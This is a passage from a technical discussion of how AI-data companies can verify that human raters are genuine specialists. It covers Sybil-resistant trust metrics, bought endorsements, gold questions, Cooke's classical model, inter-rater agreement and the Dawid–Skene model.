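All the trust that reaches the fakes has to pass through somebody in *C*, and each of those people keeps one unit. The number of fakes does not appear in the formula, but the position of the person who makes the mistake matters a great deal. If Chloe had endorsed the fakes instead, two could have got in, and they might have taken the unit that Emma needed. A mistake by Ana could have let in five.

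The formula treats the capacities as fixed, but Ruderman objects in *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* that an attacker may be able to change them. An attacker who influences a member close to Ana could get that member to endorse many gullible people, who would then be closer to Ana and have larger capacities. The trust the attacker gains can grow with the square of the effort. Matt Brubeck replied that Levien's proof holds if the attacker can only persuade people to endorse fakes. Each conclusion follows from its own assumptions, but Ruderman's assumptions are more realistic where endorsements are for sale, because a buyer can choose whom the seller endorses.

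Ruderman notes that PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, does not have this weakness. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, works in much the same way. In each round, a fraction *a* of everyone's trust returns to the people the company knows, and everyone divides the rest among those they endorse. Let *F* be the total trust held by fakes once the scores settle, and *s* the trust held by the honest people who endorsed them. The fakes can receive no more than everything that they and those people pass on, so

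$$F \le (1-a)(F+s), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad F \le \frac{1-a}{a}\,s$$

If *a* is 0.2, the fakes can hold at most four times as much trust as the people they fooled. Creating more fakes only divides this total into smaller shares. But the method only produces scores, so the company still has to choose a minimum score, and a low one would let through many fakes with small shares.

### Counting links instead of accounts

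Researchers have applied the same idea to Sybil attacks on social networks, where the links are friendships. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to one another, but needs a real person's cooperation to connect one to the honest part of the network. If that cooperation is rare, even a large group of fake accounts will have few links to the honest part.

SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues published in 2006, looks for this bottleneck by sending routes through the network. Each member fixes in advance which link a route will leave by, depending on the link it arrived on. A member accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. Two long routes through a well-connected group usually cross, but the fakes' routes can reach honest people only over the few links the attacker has obtained. Routes that enter by the same link follow the same path from there, so extra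 fakes add no new paths. In a network of *n* honest people, SybilGuard admits on the order of √*n* log *n* fakes per attacker link. SybilLimit, from 2008, uses many short routes instead of one long one and reduces this to about log *n*. In its designers' experiments with a million members, it admitted around 200 times fewer fakes.

SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced in 2012, is simpler. Trust starts at accounts the company knows to be honest. In each round, each account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after about log *n* rounds, before much trust has passed through the bottleneck to fake accounts. The company then ranks accounts by their trust per link.

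A rough calculation shows why the number of fakes doesn't matter. Suppose that honest people have *m* links among themselves, that *g* links connect them to fakes, and that a total amount of trust *T* has spread evenly among the honest people. About *T*/2*m* then crosses each link in each direction per round, so after *w* rounds the fakes have received at most about *wgT*/2*m*. To rank as high as an honest person, a fake with one link needs *T*/2*m*. The number that can do so is therefore at most about

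$$\frac{wgT/2m}{T/2m} = wg$$

With 20 rounds and 50 links to honest people, about 1,000 fakes could pass, whether the attacker had created 2,000 or two million.

SybilRank also did well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Among accounts that staff inspected after user complaints, only about 5 percent were fake.

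These defences assume that fakes have few honest friends. Boshmaf and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 102 automated accounts on Facebook, and in some conditions people accepted up to 80 percent of the accounts' friend requests. In the same year, Yang and colleagues found that fakes on Renren, a Chinese network, mostly mixed in with ordinary users instead of forming tight groups of their own. If each of 2,000 fakes has ten honest friends, *g* is 20,000 and the limit of *wg* rises to 400,000, which is too high to give any protection.

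The defences also assume that honest people are well connected to one another. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010) measured several real networks and found that random routes took much longer to spread through them than the designers had assumed, especially where links reflected close acquaintance. Viswanath and colleagues concluded in the same year that the methods essentially pick out the community around the trusted member, so they can mistake an honest but separate community for a cluster of fakes. Stricter rules for forming links therefore support the assumption that fakes struggle to gain friends, but weaken the assumption that honest people are well connected. If everyone had to meet in person, a group of Kenyan pharmacists who know only one another would look to a company in San Francisco much like a Sybil attack. The company could correct this by verifying a few pharmacists in Kenya itself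 and starting trust from them too.

### Bad endorsements and what they cost

Endorsements are cheap to buy. The Inquirer found referrals on sale for $10 to $50, and one seller's listing for Microsoft referrals had sold over 200 times at $25. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and found six kinds of abuse, including referral fraud. The median price across the six kinds was $25 per worker.

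One remedy is to make vouchers share the penalty when someone they endorsed turns out to be an impostor. If a spot check exposes a false endorsement with probability *p* and the voucher then loses *L*, selling one for a price *b* stops being worthwhile when

$$pL > b$$

A rater who earned Mercor's average of $106 an hour would lose about $4,240 from a week's suspension. If false endorsements sold for $25 each, catching 0.6 percent of them would be enough to make selling unprofitable. The penalty works only on people who have something to lose, which is a good reason to give no weight to endorsements from people who aren't raters. It also discourages honest raters from vouching. If a colleague has a 2 percent chance of later being banned, rightly or wrongly, endorsing that colleague costs an honest rater $85 on average and brings nothing in return. Many would endorse only close friends, or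 nobody. A small bonus tied to the colleague's later accuracy would help to offset this, and the platform should penalize only repeated or obvious falsehoods.

Groups whose members vouch for one another need a different remedy. OMXUS's *Vouching System*, the documentation of a small identity project, requires three endorsements from members who have met the newcomer in person, and gives less weight to members who vouch badly. Three dishonest members could still admit one fake after another until somebody noticed. A limit on endorsements only slows this down. If each member may endorse *q* people a year and each newcomer needs *k* endorsements, *N* colluding accounts can admit *Nq*/*k* new ones in a year. With five endorsements a year and three needed, 12 colluding accounts could become 32 after one year and about 85 after two. Lowering *q* slows the growth of the honest group just as much.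 Advogato's method avoids this problem because endorsements within a group create no trust, and the group has to share whatever trust reaches it from outside.

A single corrupted member can do more damage if others trust that member fully. *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* shows that with some methods, stealing one person's key is enough to get any forgery accepted. GnuPG has this weakness when it accepts a key signed by one fully trusted person, but if it relies on partly trusted signers, an attacker must corrupt three of them. An attacker can also earn trust over time. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years becoming a maintainer of xz, a compression program used in many Linux systems, and then hid a back door in it, which was discovered in 2024. In a discussion of the case, malwareminigun (2026) argued that a web of trust "would have done nothing", because Jia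 Tan already had the right to publish new versions. Another participant replied that the original maintainer could have checked who vouched for the newcomer, but conceded that the attacker could then have deceived one of the maintainer's acquaintances instead.

Expiry helps when an account has changed hands or its owner has stopped practising, because somebody has to renew the endorsement. Ghostty made even its past contributors apply again. Expiry would not have stopped Jia Tan, because his colleagues would have renewed the endorsement. Only a check of the work itself could have caught the back door. A company should therefore check the work of the raters closest to its starting points most often, since their mistakes can let in the most impostors.

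Sharing lists spreads both good and bad endorsements. *Show HN*, by a programmer called rosslazer, describes an index that gathers Vouch files from many projects and gives more weight to endorsements from projects with more stars, GitHub's version of likes. People also buy stars, so this weighting gives impostors another way to buy trust. A shared list of denounced people is riskier. If rating platforms adopted one, a specialist whom one platform banned by mistake could lose work on all of them.

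### Able people without contacts

Any system that relies on acquaintances is unfair to people who don't know anyone eligible to vouch for them. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for another way to submit. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account, but arXiv's endorsement rule itself creates the difficulty, since someone outside a university may not know an eligible endorser. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that the easiest ways for projects to protect themselves will narrow paths into open source that took decades to build. It suggests asking newcomers for small signs of real engagement before a maintainer reviews their work, but adds that if AI tools judge those signs, people could fake them as easily as the contributions.

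Ghostty's procedure is more open than arXiv's in that a stranger can earn an endorsement by describing a sensible change. A rating platform could similarly let applicants without contacts work through a few unfamiliar problems under supervision, and treat a good result as an endorsement. A pharmacist in Kisumu who passed could then vouch for a few colleagues at first, and for more once the company had checked some of their work.

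## Questions with known answers

A licence, an interview or a colleague's recommendation is only indirect evidence of how well a pharmacist can judge an answer about a dose. A company can test this more directly by giving her questions whose answers it already knows, which the industry calls gold questions. Companies usually mix them in with ordinary tasks so that raters can't tell which questions are tests.

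### From quiz to dismissal

Most platforms use gold questions in an entry quiz and then throughout the work. *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016) describes a typical arrangement for people labelling pictures of stained tissue. Newcomers had to pass a quiz of five test images. After that, every page contained four new images and one test image, which raters could not tell apart from the new ones. Raters could continue only while they got at least 60 percent of the test images right, and they had to spend at least ten seconds on each page.

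For *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, the researchers made gold questions by labelling a few clear examples by hand, and required raters to be 70 percent accurate on them. They revised or removed questions that raters consistently missed, then added questions on which three raters had all given the same answer. The platform never showed anyone the same gold question twice, so a larger set also let each person do more work.

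Preference tasks are harder to test, because two competent people can prefer different answers. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports one solution. Raters compared pairs of rules, and the rules in the test pairs differed only in the order of their conditions, so a careful rater should have had no preference. Another method is to damage a good answer on purpose. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, describe taking tasks on which reliable raters agreed and inserting common mistakes. A medical project could pair a correct answer about a dose with a copy in which "milligrams" is changed to "micrograms".

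A company can use the scores to remove raters, set their pay, or decide how much each vote counts. When choosing whom to keep, it should consider how uncertain each score is as well as how high. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports a simulation with 31 raters who each answered ten gold questions. A rule that penalised uncertain scores selected fewer than ten raters, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of a larger group chosen with the whole budget.

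### What a score shows

Suppose a company gives each rater 20 gold questions with two options each and requires 16 correct answers. If a rater gets each question right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=16}^{20} \binom{20}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{20-j}$$

The probability of passing is 0.96 for a rater who is right 90 percent of the time, 0.24 for one who is right 70 percent of the time, and 0.006 for one who guesses. In the table, the pass mark stays at 80 percent and the number of questions varies.

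| Gold questions | Pass mark | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 53% | 19% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 1.6% | practically 0 |

Twenty questions are enough to catch people who answer at random, but many people who know a little will still pass. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 applicants are specialists. If the specialists answer 90 percent of the questions correctly and everyone else guesses, about 48 specialists and six impostors pass, so specialists make up nearly 90 percent of the group. If the others answer 70 percent correctly, 226 of them pass and the specialists' share falls to about 17 percent. Using fifty questions would raise that share to 40 percent.

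The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about the same family of drugs give closer to the evidence of a handful of independent ones, because a rater who misunderstands the family will miss most of them.

### How many to use

Every gold question costs the company an ordinary answer it could have bought instead. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best compromise for tasks in which raters estimate a number, such as a price. Each rater answers *ℓ* questions, of which *k* are gold. The company uses the gold questions to estimate how far the rater tends to guess too high or too low, and corrects the other answers accordingly. The expected squared error of the final estimates is then proportional to

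$$\frac{1}{\ell-k}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The first factor grows as gold questions replace ordinary ones, and the second shrinks as the company learns more about the rater. Their product is smallest at $k=\sqrt{\ell+1}-1$, so as a rule of thumb, the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the total. A rater who answers 100 questions should get about nine gold ones, and one who answers 400 should get 19. If the company also has to learn how erratic each rater is, the best number for 100 questions rises to about 15.

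The rule came close to the best number of gold questions when 386 people predicted the results of American football games. When 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, the best number was somewhat higher than the rule gave, but following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly. Comparing raters with one another can further reduce the need for gold questions. But the students all tended to guess prices too low, and comparing their guesses could not have revealed this shared error.

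The square-root rule is designed to make the final estimates accurate, not to keep out impostors. Under the rule, a rater hired for 25 tasks would get about four gold questions, and the table shows that even five would let through half of the raters who are right 70 percent of the time. A company that uses gold questions to verify expertise therefore needs a longer test at the start, and can use the square-root rule for monitoring afterwards.

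### Paying for correct answers

Gold questions can also determine what a rater earns. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) reviews several such rules, including one that lets raters skip a question when they are unsure. In a simple version, each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the bonus by 1.25, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer cancels it. Answering then raises the expected bonus only if the rater is more than 80 percent sure, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. This is useful for expert work because a pharmacist who skips a question about veterinary drugs shows the company a limit of her knowledge. However, the rule requires raters to judge their own confidence well.

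A simpler and more common contract pays a bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a self-interested rater would respond to it. The company pays a base wage, and adds a bonus *W* if the rater's estimated effort is at least *τ*. In one version of the model, the rater's true effort *θ* is the share of questions they consider properly, and they answer the rest at random. The company can't observe *θ*, so it estimates it from the rater's answers to *n* gold questions, choosing the level of effort that would make those answers most probable.

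If a rater's effort stayed at a fixed level above the pass mark, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck would fall exponentially as the company added gold questions. But a strategic rater adjusts. More gold questions make the estimate more precise, so a smaller safety margin is enough, and the rater can save work by moving closer to the pass mark. They stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per question, this happens when

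$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = E'(\theta)$$

where *E*′(*θ*) is the cost to the rater of a little extra effort. Solving for the margin *θ* − *τ* shows that it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. The chance of missing the bonus then falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, which is far slower than exponentially. The next table compares a strategic rater with one who keeps the same margin throughout. It assumes a bonus for which the strategic rater's margin is exactly $\sqrt{\log n / n}$.

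| Gold questions | Strategic rater's margin | Strategic rater misses the bonus | Steady rater misses the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | practically 0 |

The company can still get the effort it wants by setting the pass mark slightly below that level and raising it as the number of gold questions grows. But it cannot quickly remove the luck in who receives the bonus, and because raters in this model dislike risk, it has to pay them extra to accept it. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract of this kind achieves a better rate in general. Paying in proportion to the average score reduces the loss faster, at a rate of 1/*n*, but gives the company less precise control over how much effort raters choose.

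The model assumes that raters know the pass mark and can work out how much effort is enough. Someone who spends one evening on a platform probably can't, but someone who has worked there for months may have a good sense of it.

### Choosing questions by certainty

The theory implies that gold questions should have answers that are hardly in doubt, since otherwise a wrong answer may only reflect a different opinion. They should also look like the other tasks, since otherwise raters could recognize them and make an effort only on those.

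Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find such questions cheaply. The model predicts the probability that raters would prefer the first answer, and the researchers select the questions for which this probability is furthest from 50 percent. Human experts can then check the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the most certain tenth of the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 had rated the answers in one of those datasets, so the match there shows only that two AI systems agreed.

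A test of the method used 90 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each rater saw nine pairs of answers to sensitive questions, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, meaning the correct choice was already known, and raters who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 raters, the gold questions were ordinary pairs that the reward model had scored with high confidence. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

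| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions, raters who passed | Accuracy on other questions, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary-looking gold questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, but the gap was only four percentage points larger. The experiment had 45 people in each group and seven ordinary questions per person, so this advantage is uncertain. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone was offered it. With just two gold questions, someone who guessed would have earned the bonus a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions.

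### Attention or expertise

People need no expertise to see that advice on hiding weapons in a car exhaust is less safe than advice to leave them at home, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether gold questions can detect a fake pharmacist. Selecting questions by a reward model's certainty may make them worse at detecting impostors. A model trained on ordinary raters' choices is likely to be most certain where the better answer is obvious, and an attentive impostor will get those questions right too. The model can also be certain and wrong, for instance if it has learned to favour a confident tone, and the gold set would then penalise a real pharmacist who noticed the mistake.

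To test expertise, a company should choose questions by how much better specialists do on them than outsiders. On the GPQA science questions, for example, specialists scored 65 percent and skilled outsiders 34 percent. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 11, about 88 percent of such specialists and about 4 percent of such outsiders would pass, so passing would multiply the odds that a rater is genuine by 20. On the easier questions in the first example, where specialists were right 90 percent of the time and others 70 percent, passing multiplies the odds by only four. Hard questions that even specialists often get wrong can therefore be much more informative than easy ones, as long as the company bases the pass mark on specialists' actual scores.

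It makes sense to use both easy and hard gold questions. Easy ones throughout the work show whether a rater is still paying attention at the end of a long session. Hard ones at the start, preferably supervised so that the rater can't use a chatbot, show whether the rater knows the field.

### Seed questions for specialists

A specialist should also be able to judge how sure to be of their answers. A pharmacist who is slightly unsure about a dose and looks it up is more useful than one who is confidently wrong. Cooke's classical model, a 1980s method for combining specialists' estimates, tests this judgment. Engineers and scientists have used it on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes.

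The organisers ask each specialist seed questions, which are numerical questions from the field whose answers only the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the specialist gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If the specialist judges their own uncertainty well, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values should fall into these ranges.

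The calibration score measures how well this holds. In the notation of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, *N* is the number of seed questions, *p*ₖ is the expected share in range *k* and *s*ₖ is the actual share. The organisers calculate

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and look up how often a perfectly calibrated specialist would get a *T* at least this large by chance, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This probability is the score.

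Calibration alone would reward someone who always answered "between zero and a billion". The second score, informativeness, therefore rewards narrow ranges. It is the average over the seed questions of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

where *r*ₖ is the fraction of all plausible values that range *k* covers. Each specialist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The organisers usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

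Suppose three pharmacists, one cautious, one precise and one overconfident, answer 20 seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated pharmacist, the expected numbers of true values in the four ranges are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The middle two ranges together cover half of the plausible values for the cautious pharmacist, a fifth for the precise one and a tenth for the overconfident one.

| Pharmacist | True values in each range | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
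|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 27% |
| Precise | 2, 9, 8, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1% |

Eight of the 20 true values fell outside the overconfident pharmacist's ranges, when only two should have, even though this pharmacist sounds the most knowledgeable. Calibration scores vary so much more than informativeness scores that a specialist can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Calibration scores vary even more on real panels. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of Covid-19 in English primary schools, 27 teachers answered seven seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.18 to less than one in a hundred million, and one teacher received over a fifth of the total weight.

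### Evidence for Cooke's model

The scores seem to reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which experienced teachers at a technical college did significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for concluding that their stated uncertainty was wrong. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, the researchers shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled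 panels, compared with the two or three studies expected if luck explained everything.

The researchers also calculated weights from 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Panels with these weights scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) had earlier found an advantage in 26 of 33. Tests of older studies by other researchers were less favourable. Clemen found an advantage in nine of 14, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in their first analysis but not in a second, larger one.

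Most of these comparisons measure success with the model's own scores, which may favour the model, and Cooke took part in the most positive ones. Cooke and colleagues partly address the scoring problem by also measuring how far each panel's central estimate was from the truth, which the scores don't reward directly. The typical error from simply averaging the experts' central estimates was 1.65 times as large as the error from the weighted panels, and 1.46 times as large as the error from panels that combined everyone's full ranges with equal weights. Weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12 percent compared with combining the ranges equally. A company that combined its specialists' ranges with equal weights, without scoring the specialists, would get most of the benefit.

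Weights based on a few questions are also unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the tests. Seven of them received all the weight in some tests and none in others, depending on which 13 questions the researchers used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions, and notes that each one takes up the experts' time. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of AI models and also found that they worked better with more seed questions. Accuracy rose from 85.9 percent with five questions per subject, which was lower than a simpler weighting achieved, to 87.4 percent with fifty, which was higher.

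Related questions make the problem worse. If five seed questions concern the same drug in five countries and sales were unusually high that year, a well-calibrated pharmacist may miss all five for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent. He estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

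Raters who compare chatbot answers don't normally estimate quantities, so Cooke's model is better suited to choosing the few specialists who write rubrics or settle disputes. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the model's ideal seed question as one whose answer isn't known yet but will be later, and every expert test could use such questions. For example, neither a rater nor a chatbot can look up next month's official figure for prescriptions.

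### Who writes the key

All of these methods assume that the company's answers are right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that academics wrote to test AI systems, shows that this assumption is risky. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 percent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. The exam's creators then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. In 2026 a project called HLE-Verified reviewed the whole exam, confirming 641 questions, revising 1,170 and marking 689 as uncertain.

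How the creators chose questions probably contributed to the errors. They kept questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a wrong answer key makes a question look hard because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. They also let reviewers skip a full check of an answer if it would take more than five minutes. A company that looks for hard gold questions runs the same risk, which is another reason to require that independent specialists agree on the answer before outsiders try the question.

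Even a few wrong answers in the key can exclude most of the people the company wants. In the example with 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of passing if the key is correct. That chance falls to 77 percent if the key is wrong on two questions, and to 31 percent if it is wrong on four. An impostor who shares the key writer's misconceptions would still get the marks that the specialist loses.

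The usual remedy for faulty gold questions is to drop those that many raters miss, as *SemStyle* did. *SemStyle* also let raters challenge an answer, and some did so successfully. For expert work, dropping these questions can backfire. If most of the raters are impostors, a correct question that only specialists can answer will look faulty, and the company may throw out its best test. The company should therefore check whether raters who did well on the other gold questions missed this one, and ask a verified specialist to decide whether it is faulty.

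Adding questions on which three raters agree has a similar weakness. If each rater is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, only about one unanimous answer in 700 is wrong. If each is right 70 percent of the time, about one in 14 is wrong.

### Keeping gold questions useful

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that colluding raters can learn to recognise gold questions if the set is small and the company keeps reusing it. The most obvious defence is to use a larger set and regularly retire questions from it. A company that has 2,000 gold questions and retires each one after 50 uses can give 20 questions each to 5,000 raters before it needs new ones. Inserting mistakes into good answers is an easy way to make new questions, but someone still has to check that each mistake makes the answer worse and that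 nothing else about the answer reveals that it was altered.

Companies can also choose the test questions after the rater has finished, by picking some of the rater's ordinary answers at random and having a specialist judge them. Raters can't tell these questions from the rest of their work, and there is no fixed set to memorise. But this method takes more of the specialist's time, because they have to answer new questions for every rater instead of writing a key once.

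Some gold questions are more useful when raters can recognise them. With visible gold, raters learn immediately whether they were right, so the test also trains them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked raters to draw boxes around every face in a photograph. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried paying more for crowded pictures, paying bonuses, splitting up the task, and having raters improve one another's work, but only visible gold improved the results. Their best version tested raters before and during the work, gave warnings and bonuses based on their test results, and raised accuracy by 7.5 percent compared with no visible gold.

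Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Gadiraju and others, in which training with such feedback improved performance by 5 percent and reduced the time taken by 40 percent across four kinds of task. None of these tasks required professional expertise. Visible gold can teach a pharmacist how the company wants her to weigh a missing warning against a clumsy sentence, but it won't teach a layperson pharmacology. It might teach an impostor enough about the common questions to pass a hidden test, so the company should never use the same question for both training and testing.

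### Checking the checkers

When specialists judge other raters' answers, someone has to check the specialists' work. The simplest arrangement is for one trusted supervisor to oversee everybody. If the supervisor checks a given rater with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *C* for a mistake, a rater who makes mistakes at a rate *e* expects to lose *pCe*. The penalty makes care worthwhile only if *pC* is large enough, so the supervisor can't let *p* shrink as the workforce grows. To check one in ten of 10,000 raters, the supervisor would have to review 1,000 answers.

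De Alfaro and colleagues propose arranging the raters in layers instead. The supervisor shares one task with each of, say, ten people in the top layer. Each of them shares one task with ten people in the layer below, and so on. Four layers hold 11,110 people, but the supervisor still checks only ten answers. People in the top layer work carefully because the supervisor may penalise them, so their answers are a reliable standard for checking the second layer. The same reasoning applies to each layer below. The researchers prove that the incentive doesn't weaken with depth if the penalty is large enough, the tasks have answers that someone can check, and raters know which layer they are in. The arrangement wastes little work because the answers raters use to check others are also ratings the company can use.

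An incentive to be careful does not by itself identify impostors. Suppose a reviewer and a rater each choose the right one of two answers 90 percent of the time. They will disagree on 18 percent of the tasks they share. A rater who is right only 70 percent of the time will disagree with the same reviewer on 34 percent. One shared task can hardly distinguish the two raters, so the company has to count disagreements over many tasks, preferably with several reviewers.

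The result also depends heavily on who reviews at the top layer. If the reviewer is an impostor who is right 70 percent of the time, the specialist disagrees with them on 34 percent of tasks and a fellow impostor does on 42 percent, which halves the difference between the two raters. If the impostors share the same misconceptions, the specialist may look like the worse rater. The proof requires enough competent people in the crowd, and the company can improve on that by reserving the top layer for specialists whose licences it has confirmed and who have passed hard gold questions under supervision. OpenAI promoted reviewers in GDPval on a similar principle.

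## Judging raters when no right answer is known

Gold questions work only where somebody can write an answer key. Two competent psychiatrists may prefer different replies to a person who feels hopeless, and nothing that happens later will show which was right. For such judgments, a company can compare raters with one another or with their own earlier answers. These comparisons are good for finding carelessness, but they don't reliably distinguish an impostor from a specialist with an unusual opinion.

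### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who label 100 replies as safe or unsafe will agree on many of them by luck, especially if nearly all the replies are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 replies safe and agree on 84. Chance alone would produce 82 agreements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.11. If each had called half the replies safe, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

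Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, even if some skipped questions, and to scales on which 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

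A low kappa between two raters doesn't show who is at fault. Suppose each question has two options that are equally likely to be right, and raters make their mistakes independently. The kappa between raters with accuracies *p* and *q* is then (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). Two specialists who are each right 90 percent of the time have a kappa of 0.64. A specialist paired with someone who is right 60 percent of the time has a kappa of 0.16, but so do two raters who are both right 70 percent of the time. Unclear instructions would also lower kappa. A high kappa doesn't prove expertise either, since two laypeople who always pick the longer answer would have a kappa of 1.

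Adding a third rater makes it possible to work out who is more accurate. Under the same assumptions,

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{\kappa_{AB}\,\kappa_{AC}}{\kappa_{BC}}$$

If rater A has a kappa of 0.16 with both B and C, and B and C have 0.04 with each other, the right-hand side is 0.64 and A must be right 90 percent of the time. (Someone who was *wrong* 90 percent of the time, working with two others who were usually wrong, would produce the same figures, so the company also has to assume that most raters do better than guessing.)

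### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that makes this kind of inference for any number of raters and answers. They developed it to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of the rater choosing each possible answer for each true one. The table therefore distinguishes a rater who misses dangerous replies from one who flags safe ones.

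If the company knew the right answers, it could find each rater's error rates by counting. If it knew the error rates, it could work out the most probable answers. It knows neither, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as right for the moment.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates from those answers, and how common each answer is.
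3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities instead of certain answers, until the figures stop changing.

Let *p*ᵢ(*k*) be the probability that *k* is the right answer to question *i*, and *z*ᵢₘ the answer that rater *m* gave. In slightly different notation, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) states steps 2 and 3 as

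$$\theta_m(k,j) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}, \qquad p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(k, z_{im})$$

where *θ*ₘ(*k*, *j*) is the estimated probability that rater *m* answers *j* when *k* is right, and *π*ₖ is how common answer *k* is.

Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90 percent of the time works with two impostors who are right 60 percent of the time. With two equally common options, the multiplication in step 3 amounts to adding up votes, each with the weight

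$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

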